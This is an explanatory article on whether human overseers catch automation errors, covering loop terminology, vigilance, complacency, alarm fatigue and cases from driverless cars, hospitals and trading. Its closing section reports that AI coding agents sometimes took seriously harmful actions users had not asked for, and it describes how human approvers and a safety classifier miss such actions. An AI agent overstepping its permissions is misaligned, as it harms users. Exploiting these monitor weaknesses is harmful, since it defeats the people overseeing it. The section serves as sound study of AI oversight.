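# Can people be relied on to intervene in time when an automated system escalates a high-stakes decision?

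## When an automated system hands a decision to a person

Human oversight of automation means assigning a person to watch a machine that makes decisions and giving them the means to stop or correct it. Airlines, hospitals, power stations, armies and driverless-taxi companies all rely on it, and the European Union requires it by law for high-risk artificial intelligence. It is meant to ensure that someone catches the machine's errors, and psychologists and engineers have spent decades testing whether people can. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can produce an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do it.

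On the morning of January 12, 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi stopped opposite a school bus in Austin, Texas. The bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, so state law required the car to wait. The car's software sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes the incident in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

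In Austin, the machine was right to stop, and a person's answer led it to resume. People usually imagine the opposite, with a machine going wrong and a person stepping in.

An automated system escalates when it passes a decision, a warning or a request for approval to a person. A person overrides the system when they decide to stop, reverse or disregard what it does or recommends. The Austin car escalated, and the person did not need to override it, because a correct "Yes" would have kept the car stopped.

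### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers describe a person's role in these systems with a loop metaphor from control theory. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces it to a 1965 review for NASA, which divided control systems into closed loops without a human and systems with a human in the loop. "Human in the loop" now usually means that the system cannot act until a person approves. "Human on the loop" means that the system acts by itself while a person watches and may stop it.

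If a distracted supervisor doesn't respond, a system that needs approval waits, which causes a delay, but a system that acts unless someone objects goes ahead.

Officials have promised both arrangements. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who then led the North American air defense command, told a Senate committee that US forces had to move from "human in the loop" to "human on the loop" to act "at the speed of relevance". Four years later the Defense Department's chief AI officer, Craig Martell, doubted that a human could stay in the loop for every autonomous decision. The government kept the stricter promise for nuclear weapons. A 2024 White House framework barred agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision.

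DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer who collected these statements, thinks the Defense Department should stop evaluating AI in these terms. One objection is that whether a person is in the loop or on it depends on which process is being described. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop for driving the car, but on the loop for keeping a distance from the car ahead. The Austin assistant is just as hard to classify. The software sent a question about the bus to a person in Michigan, but nobody there drove the car, and the NTSB defines remote assistance as information or advice to the vehicle.

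DiNapoli's other, more serious complaint is that the phrase sets no minimum for the quality of the person's involvement, so someone who approves requests without reading them is as much in the loop as someone who studies each one. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, IHRC (2013), met the same problem with weapons. They defined a human-on-the-loop weapon by the operator's power to intervene and break off an attack, but still counted some weapons that technically have such an operator as "fully autonomous". The two terms remain useful for stating whose action the machine is waiting for, but they are not evidence that the person will act well.

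### Levels of automation

In-the-loop and on-the-loop arrangements are parts of a longer scale. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, proposed ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer lists the options, at level 3 it narrows them down, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, which is the human in the loop. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the computer acts, and at level 7 the computer acts and then reports. On-the-loop supervision falls around levels 6 and 7. At level 8 the computer reports only if asked, at level 9 it reports only if its own rules call for it, and at level 10 it acts without reference to anyone.

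A single number can't fully describe a machine that does several jobs at different levels of automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four functions: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the Austin case, cameras and software gathered the information, and a person supplied one piece of the analysis, whether the bus had its signals on. Choosing to drive and driving were both automated, so when the person answered wrongly, the car acted on that answer with no further human check.

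Car makers use a related scale from 0 to 5, on which the Austin car was Level 4. A Level 4 car does all the driving within a limited area and needs no driver to take over, but the Austin car still sent a question to a person. High automation may make escalations rarer, but it does not eliminate them.

The levels have had many critics. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that a single scale from human control to automation implies that more of one means less of the other, when a good design can offer plenty of both. Surgical robots, for instance, automate a great deal and give the surgeon finer control than bare hands would. Sheridan was surprised at how seriously people took the scale. According to Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the scale was meant to counter the notion that a system is either automated or not, and never to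 guide designers. The scale also does not measure performance, since two operators at level 5 have the same authority but one may be far better at using it.

### The argument for relying on people

The reason for keeping a person at all is a division of labor: the machine does the routine work and the person deals with whatever falls outside it. Bainbridge (1983), in the paper "Ironies of Automation", called leaving the operator responsible for abnormal conditions the "classic" approach. In the same year the National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) described the jobs that result, in which operators have very high levels of responsibility and very little to do. As an argument for safety, the arrangement rests on four premises:

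1. When the machine errs, the person notices.
2. Having noticed, the person judges rightly what to do.
3. The person has time to act on that judgment.
4. The person can make the decision take effect.

Therefore people catch the machine's errors.

The conclusion follows if the premises always hold. In practice each of them holds some of the time, and then the chance of a successful intervention is a product:

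P(error caught) = P(notices) × P(judges rightly, given noticing) × P(has time, given both) × P(takes effect, given all three)

If each of the four probabilities is 0.95, their product is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, so nearly one error in five gets through even though each step looks dependable. These figures are illustrative and don't come from an experiment, but the same calculation applies to other values. Catching 95 percent of errors would require a probability of about 0.987 at every step. The product also can't exceed its smallest factor, so if a stop button works only half the time, training can't raise the overall probability above one half.

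The word "given" matters because multiplying four success rates measured in separate experiments assumes that the failures are unrelated, which may well be false. Suppose each condition fails on 5 percent of occasions. If the failures never fall on the same occasion, 20 percent of errors get through. If they always do, as when an exhausted operator fails at everything at once, only 5 percent get through. Multiplying the success rates gives a figure of 18.5 percent, which is close to the worst case.

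Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked computer scientists and psychologists to check an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Spending longer on one answer would have improved the judgment on it but left less time for the rest.

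In Austin, the assistant's judgment failed, though the NTSB had not yet determined the cause when it published its account in March 2026. The prompt drew the assistant's attention to the bus, so the assistant knew there was a decision to make. The car was lawfully stopped, so waiting longer would have done little harm. The car also acted on the assistant's answer, so the problem was not a failure to carry it out.

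Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, divide the problem differently. For them, an effective overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (knowing enough to see the risk and what would avert it), self-control, and fitting intentions. Epistemic access covers both noticing and judging. Causal power is the ability to make a decision take effect, and one of their examples of its absence is a broken stop button. They do not list time separately. The four premises above omit self-control and intentions, and treat a bored or unwilling operator as one who fails to notice or judges badly. Their list suits an employer who has to choose and equip an overseer, while a sequence of steps is more useful for finding out where a particular intervention failed.

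### Stopping a wrong machine and acting on a right one

The discussion so far has assumed that the machine is wrong. A well-built machine is right most of the time, and then the person's task is to let it proceed or to act on its warning. A reliable person must do this as well as intervene when the machine is wrong. Gaube and colleagues make a similar distinction between detecting errors and a more demanding standard, which requires the overseer to correct faulty outputs and also trust sound ones.

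A miss is a real danger that nobody acts on, and a false alarm is a warning given when there is no danger. The base rate is the proportion of occasions with a real danger among all those when the system could raise an alarm.

Suppose a warning system scans 10,000 situations, ten of which are dangerous. It detects all ten but also sounds on 1 percent of the harmless situations, which makes about 100 false alarms. An operator who dismisses every warning will be right about 100 times out of 110 but will miss all ten dangers. That operator would have a perfect record if judged only on the false alarms. A record made up only of false warnings, such as the well-known nuclear ones that officers rightly disbelieved, therefore cannot establish that operators are reliable.

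When a machine is rarely wrong, even a low rate of needless overrides can cancel the benefit of the needed ones. Suppose the machine is right in 99 percent of cases and the person catches 81 percent of its errors, as in the illustration above. Over 10,000 cases, the machine makes 100 errors and the person corrects 81 of them. If the person also wrongly overrides the machine in 1 percent of the 9,900 cases it got right, that adds 99 new errors, and the pair does worse than the machine alone. To do better than the machine, the person must wrongly override fewer than about one in 122 of its correct decisions. This calculation treats every mistake as equally bad. A great many needless stops are acceptable if a missed danger does a thousand times more harm than a needless stop, but fewer are if stopping is itself dangerous.

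Designers sometimes take the choice away from the person. One of Shneiderman's examples is the interlock that stops pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear indicates that the plane is on the ground. Shneiderman treats excessive human control as a danger alongside excessive automation. Sterz and colleagues note that many AI systems were built to improve on human experts, which makes it awkward that the same experts then oversee them.

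Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said in a statement carried by Education Week (2026) that the company's cars perform more safely around school buses than human drivers do. That may be true, since five other passenger vehicles passed the same stopped bus that morning. But comparing the cars with human drivers does not show whether the remote assistants make the cars safer than they would be without them, and on January 12 the assistant made things worse.

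### Correction after the event

People other than operators can also correct a machine. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which tries to stop a single bad output, from systemic oversight, in which people study results over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system. Societies do something similar through regulators, courts, newspapers and recalls. They see a technology's harms, find the cause and make changes step by step, which can be called gradual correction. The second half of the subject is whether gradual correction makes up for what operators miss, and does so soon enough.

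The Austin school district had been reporting since the start of the school year that Waymo cars were passing its stopped buses. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an inquiry on October 17, 2025, and on December 10 Waymo notified the agency of a recall to update the software in 3,067 vehicles. The car that sent the query about the bus drove past it a month later. Two days after that, the district reported another incident, involving a bus on a special-needs route.

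## Attention when the system is usually right

In Austin, the car's question alerted the remote assistant. Many failures come without a question or an alarm, so the person has to notice them unaided. Psychologists have found two main reasons why people miss them. One is the vigilance decrement, in which people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch. The other is automation complacency, in which people check a system too little because it has usually been right.

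Time spent watching causes the vigilance decrement, which occurs even without automation. Complacency depends on how reliable the machine has been and on whether other tasks compete for the person's attention. A rest break can help a tired watcher, but it doesn't give someone who trusts the machine a new reason to check it.

### Watching for rare signals

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could search for submarines before they began to miss them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test and published the results in 1948. Participants sat for two hours in front of a blank clock face whose pointer moved one step each second. Twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps, and the participant had to press a key. They missed about 16 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour and 26 percent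 in the second. The miss rate then rose only slightly, to 28 percent in the last half hour. Shorter sessions, rest breaks and feedback all helped, and amphetamines helped for a while.

Bainbridge concluded from this research that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. On that view, monitoring for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible" and must be left to an automatic alarm. Mackworth's participants did better than this suggests, still catching 72 percent of the signals in their fourth half hour. But if an operator has a 72 percent chance of noticing a fault, the chance of a successful intervention can be no higher. The clock test was also easier than monitoring a good automated system, because it gave people 24 signals an hour, whereas such a system may not fail once in a month.

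### A good record and a busy operator

In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested how well people supervise an automated monitor. In a simplified flight simulation, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. Sometimes the system failed to correct a fault, and the participant was supposed to step in. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

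Participants caught about 82 percent of the failures when the system's reliability varied but only about 33 percent when it was constant. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When people had only the gauges to monitor, they caught failures very efficiently whether or not reliability was constant. So the people with three tasks were able to see the failures, but they were looking elsewhere, and a system that behaved consistently gave them little reason to check the gauges.

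Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the later research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They confirmed that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, the related tendency to give a system's output too much weight. These findings are a problem for organizations whose main safeguard is an experienced, trained operator.

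Reports from working pilots are consistent with this. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the research organization MITRE, describes an analysis of 143 aviation incidents from 1986 to 1992. The most common lapse in awareness was a failure to monitor, and the most common reason for it was distraction by another task. Gawron also gives the example of the 1972 crash of an Eastern Airlines jet near Miami, in which the crew were busy with a landing-gear light and did not notice the plane losing height.

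Some people are more prone to complacency than others. Gawron also describes an experiment with 40 students in which those who scored high on a questionnaire about trust in automation did worse at monitoring a system for failures. They also tended to be more easily bored. Employers might get better monitoring by choosing operators carefully, though a test on students doesn't show how much better.

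### What automation leaves for people to do

Bainbridge argues more broadly that automation removes much of what a person needs to supervise it. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer did not know how to automate, which tend to be the rare and difficult cases.

In those cases, operators need skills they no longer practice. An experienced operator of an industrial plant can change its output smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills fade without use, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner when taking over. By then something has probably gone wrong, and the operator needs more skill than usual. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people acquire it by acting and seeing the results.

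The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone monitoring an automated system has no such preparation when they suddenly have to step in.

Automatic control can hide a fault from the operator. Suppose a controller keeps the liquid in a tank at a constant level by opening the inlet valve whenever the level drops. If the tank springs a slow leak, the level stays normal and the operator sees nothing wrong until the valve is fully open and the controller can no longer compensate.

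The obvious remedies have drawbacks. Managers can require operators to keep a log of readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Simulators help prepare operators for known faults, but no one can simulate an unknown one. Bainbridge's simplest suggestion is to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* lists a similar practice, encouraging pilots to fly by hand on occasion, among the lessons of decades of cockpit automation. The most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training, which Bainbridge calls perhaps the final irony.

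### Evidence on loss of skill

Bainbridge worried that plants in 1983 relied on former manual operators, and that later generations would lack their skills. Doctors have recently produced some of the best measurements of whether this happens by studying colonoscopy, a bowel examination in which AI software can mark possible polyps on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues measured how often 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers found adenomas, which can turn into cancer, when working without AI. The doctors found at least one in 28.4 percent of examinations in the three months before the centers introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent of unassisted examinations in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning that reports these results, found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill. It also cautions that the study was a simple before-and-after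 comparison, so seasonal variation or a change in the mix of patients might explain the drop.

A newer trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of examinations before they had the software and 27.2 percent after they stopped using it, a difference well within chance variation. Inexperienced doctors did better while they had the software, and afterward performed about as well as they had before using it.

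Timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. Their result does not rule out a modest lasting loss, because the plausible change in experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp ranged from a 24 percent fall to a 12 percent rise.

AI may even help beginners learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who had trained with it got better results in later colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors. But none of this fully tests Bainbridge's argument, because a doctor using AI software still steers the instrument and searches the bowel in every examination, while a plant operator may go months without touching the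 controls.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a cabin camera.

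| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle," "other" and "bicycle" and predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back emergency braking for one second, with no alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
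| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Begins to steer |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her previous locations, so it could not tell that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not allowed for people who cross away from a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking, partly because the two radar systems might interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. Without these safeguards, the pedestrian's safety depended on the operator noticing her.

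The NTSB found that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond. The operator's phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving, the operator spent 34 percent of the time looking down toward the bottom of the center console, where the phone was. One of these looks, on an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, lasted 26.5 seconds.

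The NTSB attributes this distraction to automation complacency, and the details mostly support this. The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. The vigilance decrement is a weaker explanation, because the 26.5-second look came only about 15 minutes into the drive on public roads. The same trip shows how much an alarm can help. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car sounded an alert that the automation was disengaging, and the operator took over three seconds later.

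The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Watching television at work is misconduct, which may limit what the crash can tell us about attention, but the problem seems to have extended beyond one operator. Uber's managers checked the cabin videos only infrequently, yet they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. In the autumn of 2017, Uber also went from two operators per car to one. This allowed it to run more cars, but it removed a second person to watch the road, who was also the person most likely to object to the phone.

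### Looking at the road without expecting a failure

After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds. Meanwhile, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had tested whether keeping a driver's eyes on the road is enough (*Automation Expectation Mismatch*, 2018).

In one study, 106 Volvo employees who did not work on driving automation each supervised a car for 30 minutes on a test track while it steered itself and followed another car at up to 70 kilometers per hour. Then the car in front swerved and revealed a stationary object about three seconds ahead, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag. For 76 of the drivers, the test car did nothing to avoid it.

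The researchers had told these 76 drivers to supervise the car and intervene when necessary. Some had also taken a class on the system's limitations, with videos of what to do. The car reminded drivers to watch the road if they looked away and, in some tests, to keep their hands on the wheel. The reminders worked, but 21 of the 76 (28 percent) still hit the object while looking straight at it.

Victor and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch of expectations, in which the drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act. To notice this kind of failure, a driver has to realize that the car will not respond, but half an hour of flawless driving suggests that it will. The failure falls between noticing and judging rightly, the first two conditions for a successful intervention. Eye-tracking cameras are therefore of limited use to a supervisor, because many of these drivers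 would have been rated as attentive.

The setting may have exaggerated the effect. The drivers worked for the company that made the car, and two test leaders rode with them, so they may have assumed that nobody would let them crash. Some people also wouldn't think a garbage bag was worth braking for. But the effect could be stronger in owners, who may have had months of good experience with the system, while these drivers had known it for only half an hour. A follow-up, *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019), used recordings of 54 of the drivers to look for behavior earlier in the drive that would identify those likely to crash. If such signs prove reliable, a car could warn the driver or disengage before the emergency.

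### Whether complacency is rational

Complacency may be a sensible use of limited attention rather than a defect. Checking takes effort, and if the system almost never fails, that effort is almost always wasted. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency, because even someone who checks at the ideal rate will be looking elsewhere some of the time. An operator is complacent only when they check less often than the situation warrants.

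How often that is depends on the stakes. Checking is worthwhile when

p × q × L > c

where p is the chance of a failure during the period, q is the chance that checking prevents the harm, L is the size of the loss and c is the cost of the effort. Suppose a car fails once in 50,000 runs and an attentive operator prevents half of the resulting accidents. If a failure means a $500 dent, attention is worth half a cent per run, and the operator may as well read a book. If a failure kills someone, and we count the death as a $10 million loss, attention is worth $100 per run. The car is equally reliable in both cases, but inattention is reasonable in one and reckless in the other.

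The calculation also depends on who bears the loss. In Tempe the pedestrian died and the operator was unhurt. Operators who consider only the risk to themselves will therefore check less than the public would want. An employer can correct this by monitoring operators and penalizing inattention. Uber's rules provided for dismissal, but this was a weak deterrent because supervisors rarely looked at the videos.

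Operators also have to estimate p from their own experience, which is usually far too short. Suppose all 73 of the Tempe operator's earlier runs had gone without a dangerous failure. A car that failed dangerously once in every 50 runs would still have a 23 percent chance of producing that record, so the operator could not have told it from a car a thousand times safer.

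## Repeated alarms and repeated requests for approval

People don't have to keep watching a system that has an alarm, and even the distracted operator in Tempe responded promptly to one earlier in the trip. But people respond promptly only while they trust the alarm. If it sounds many times a day and almost never matters, they respond more slowly or stop responding, which is called alarm fatigue. Approval fatigue is the same effect with requests for permission, where people start approving requests without reading them.

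### Why most alarms for rare events are false

Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real. Let b be the base rate, d the chance that the system sounds when there is a danger, and f the chance that it sounds when there is none. Then

P(real, given an alarm) = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose the system detects 99 percent of dangers, sounds on 1 percent of harmless occasions, and faces one real danger in every 10,000 occasions. In a million occasions, the 100 dangers will set off 99 alarms, and the 999,900 harmless occasions will set off 9,999 false alarms. So only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or one in 102.

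Such an alarm is still informative, because it raises the chance of danger from one in 10,000 to about one in 100. But danger was so unlikely to begin with that the alarm is probably false. The same arithmetic applies to warnings of nuclear attack, an even rarer danger.

Even if the system caught every danger, only 1 alarm in 101 would be real. To make half of the alarms real, the designer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. Designers often face pressure to accept more false alarms, because a more sensitive setting catches a few more dangers and a manufacturer may fear blame for a missed death more than complaints about noise.

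Suppose that checking an alarm takes five minutes. With one real alarm in 102, the operator spends about eight and a half hours checking for each danger found. That time is well spent if the danger is fatal and the operator has nothing else to do. If checking takes the operator away from someone who needs help now, skipping a particular alarm may be the right decision. But the same reasoning applies to every alarm, including the real ones, so an operator who follows it consistently will miss every danger, despite having a good reason to skip each alarm.

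Experience tends to strengthen the habit, because at these rates there is a 37 percent chance that an operator's first 100 alarms will all be false.

### Hospital monitors

Much of the evidence on alarm fatigue comes from hospitals. A bedside monitor tracks readings such as heart rate and blood oxygen and sounds an alarm when one of them crosses a limit. *Association between exposure to non-actionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) cites earlier findings that over 90 percent of alarms in children's intensive care, and over 70 percent in adult intensive care, have no relevance to the patient's safety. The researchers' own video recordings from a children's hospital in Philadelphia showed that 99 percent of alarms in regular units needed no action, according to The Hospitalist's *99% of Medical-Device Monitoring Alerts Not Actionable* (2015).

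Some of these alarms come from accurate readings. A child's oxygen level may really dip below the limit but recover before anyone arrives. Bonafide and colleagues therefore ask whether an alarm was actionable instead of calling it "true" or "false". An accurate alarm that needs no action affects the nurse in much the same way as a false one.

Nurses can face more alarms than they have time to answer. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) gives a figure of up to 152 alarms per patient per day outside intensive care, of which as few as 1 percent are clinically important. At those rates, a nurse with four patients would get 304 alarms in a 12-hour shift, about three of them important. Spending two minutes on each alarm would take a little over ten hours and leave too little time for the rest of the job, so the nurse would have to choose which alarms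 to skip.

Bonafide and colleagues used the videos to count the non-actionable alarms that a nurse had recently heard from a patient, and then timed the nurse's response to that patient's next alarm. Nurses who had heard more non-actionable alarms took longer to respond. Similarly, in laboratory experiments cited in the paper, people exposed to many false alarms quickly learned to ignore them or respond more slowly.

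The hospital result is weaker evidence than the laboratory one. The researchers called their work exploratory, and the sample was too small to adjust for several other influences at once. A nurse who hears many alarms on a hectic day may respond slowly because they are busy. A nurse may also know that a particular child's monitor goes off whenever the child wriggles, in which case a slow response reflects good judgment rather than fatigue.

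In a larger follow-up, the mean response time was over ten minutes, and fewer than 1 percent of the alarms were actionable, according to *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). Because almost all the alarms required no action, the mean does not show how quickly nurses reached the few children who needed them.

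Short alarms also encourage staff to wait. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* covers a newborn unit in Kenya where the monitors produced 565,413 alarms, 87 percent of which lasted 30 seconds or less. A nurse there who waits half a minute will usually find that the alarm has stopped, which slightly reinforces the delay each time.

In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor in alarm-related unexpected deaths and serious injuries, which hospitals call sentinel events. The ranking covers only events that involved alarms, so it doesn't show how often alarm fatigue leads to a patient's death.

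### Ninety-seven emails at Knight Capital

People can also miss a warning because nobody has designated the message as a warning. On August 1, 2012, the brokerage firm Knight Capital, which then accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost over $460 million after 45 minutes of unintended trading. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated and described the sequence of events in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

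To join a new program at the New York Stock Exchange, Knight had to install new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed one server, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check. That server still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders carried a flag that had once switched it on. A counter had originally stopped the function when a customer's order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function, so Power Peg would keep sending orders once it was switched on.

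At about 8:01 a.m., one of Knight's systems began to email a group of staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled", and it sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not review such messages when they came in. After the market opened, Knight's system traded more than 397 million shares while processing 212 customer orders.

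Senior staff saw the unwanted positions building up at the opening. Their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not show the limits the positions were breaching, and lagged when trading was heavy. Technicians tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which let incoming orders activate Power Peg on those servers too. They already had 97 emails that named the faulty function, but nobody used them to diagnose the problem.

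This may not have been alarm fatigue in the strict sense, because the SEC does not report how many similar emails the staff usually received. Knight's mistake was to send an important message through a channel that people had learned to leave unread. The wording probably made the problem worse, since staff could have read "Power Peg disabled" as good news about a function that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

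Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). The SEC concluded that the firm could have prevented the losses if its monitoring procedures had included these 97 emails. That is probably right, but it is harder to turn into a general rule. If Knight had treated every automated error email as an alarm, its staff would have received many alarms, very few of them about real problems, and might have ignored those as well.

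### Approving the actions of a coding agent

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Many of these agents ask the user for permission before they take a risky step, and the requests can number in the hundreds per day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93 percent of permission requests. Anthropic's later figure, from August 2026, is 97 percent.

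A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because if 97 percent of commands are fine, a perfect reviewer will approve 97 percent of all commands. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, but only 3 percent of individual requests. This suggests that people may read plans more closely, though the plans may also be wrong more often. To separate carelessness from good judgment, researchers have to insert commands that a careful reader would refuse and count how many of them are approved.

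Anthropic ran such a test and published it in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, an automated check that decides whether an agent's action may go ahead.

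The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent), and the classifier blocked 937 (89 percent). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The remaining cells of the table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
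| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that got past the classifier. If the two erred independently, the testers would have stopped about 16, or 13.6 percent, and a gap that large would arise by chance well under 1 percent of the time. Some of the commands were probably hard for both to recognize. Adding the testers' decisions to the classifier's would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

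That figure may understate what a person could add, because these testers reviewed every request. Someone who saw only the few requests that a classifier was unsure about might read them more carefully, though the study did not test this.

Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor results. They stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Even early in a session, before its prompts could tire them, testers let through about 83 percent of the dangerous commands, so most of the failures need another explanation. The testers may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work, not understood the commands,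 or not cared what happened to a computer that was not theirs.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to justify making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted files, which could have made them less careful than they would be at work. Knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study gives a success rate for the group but doesn't show whether a few people would catch nearly all such commands or everyone would catch a small share.

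Data from real sessions are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those using the classifier. However, users chose their own mode, so those who approved manually may have been doing different work. The harm ratings also came from an AI model.

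Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifier on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, and it missed 17 percent of them. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. It also blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, a classifier with these error rates would be correct in only one of every 49 blocks, so it would have the same base-rate problem as a hospital monitor. Unlike a monitor's false alarm, though, a wrong block usually doesn't require anyone to check, because the agent just tries another approach.

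Anthropic does not recommend the classifier for everything. It described the early version as arguably a step backward for users who check every action carefully, and in August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice depends on people reading more carefully when they know the stakes are high. The experiment did not test whether they do, because it did not vary the stakes, and survey evidence gives some reason to doubt it.

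### How developers supervise agents at work

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. It asked about seven types of action, such as reading sensitive files and running destructive commands, and 64 percent of the developers said they often approved at least one type without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that an agent wrote, 61 percent said this, compared with 67 percent of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

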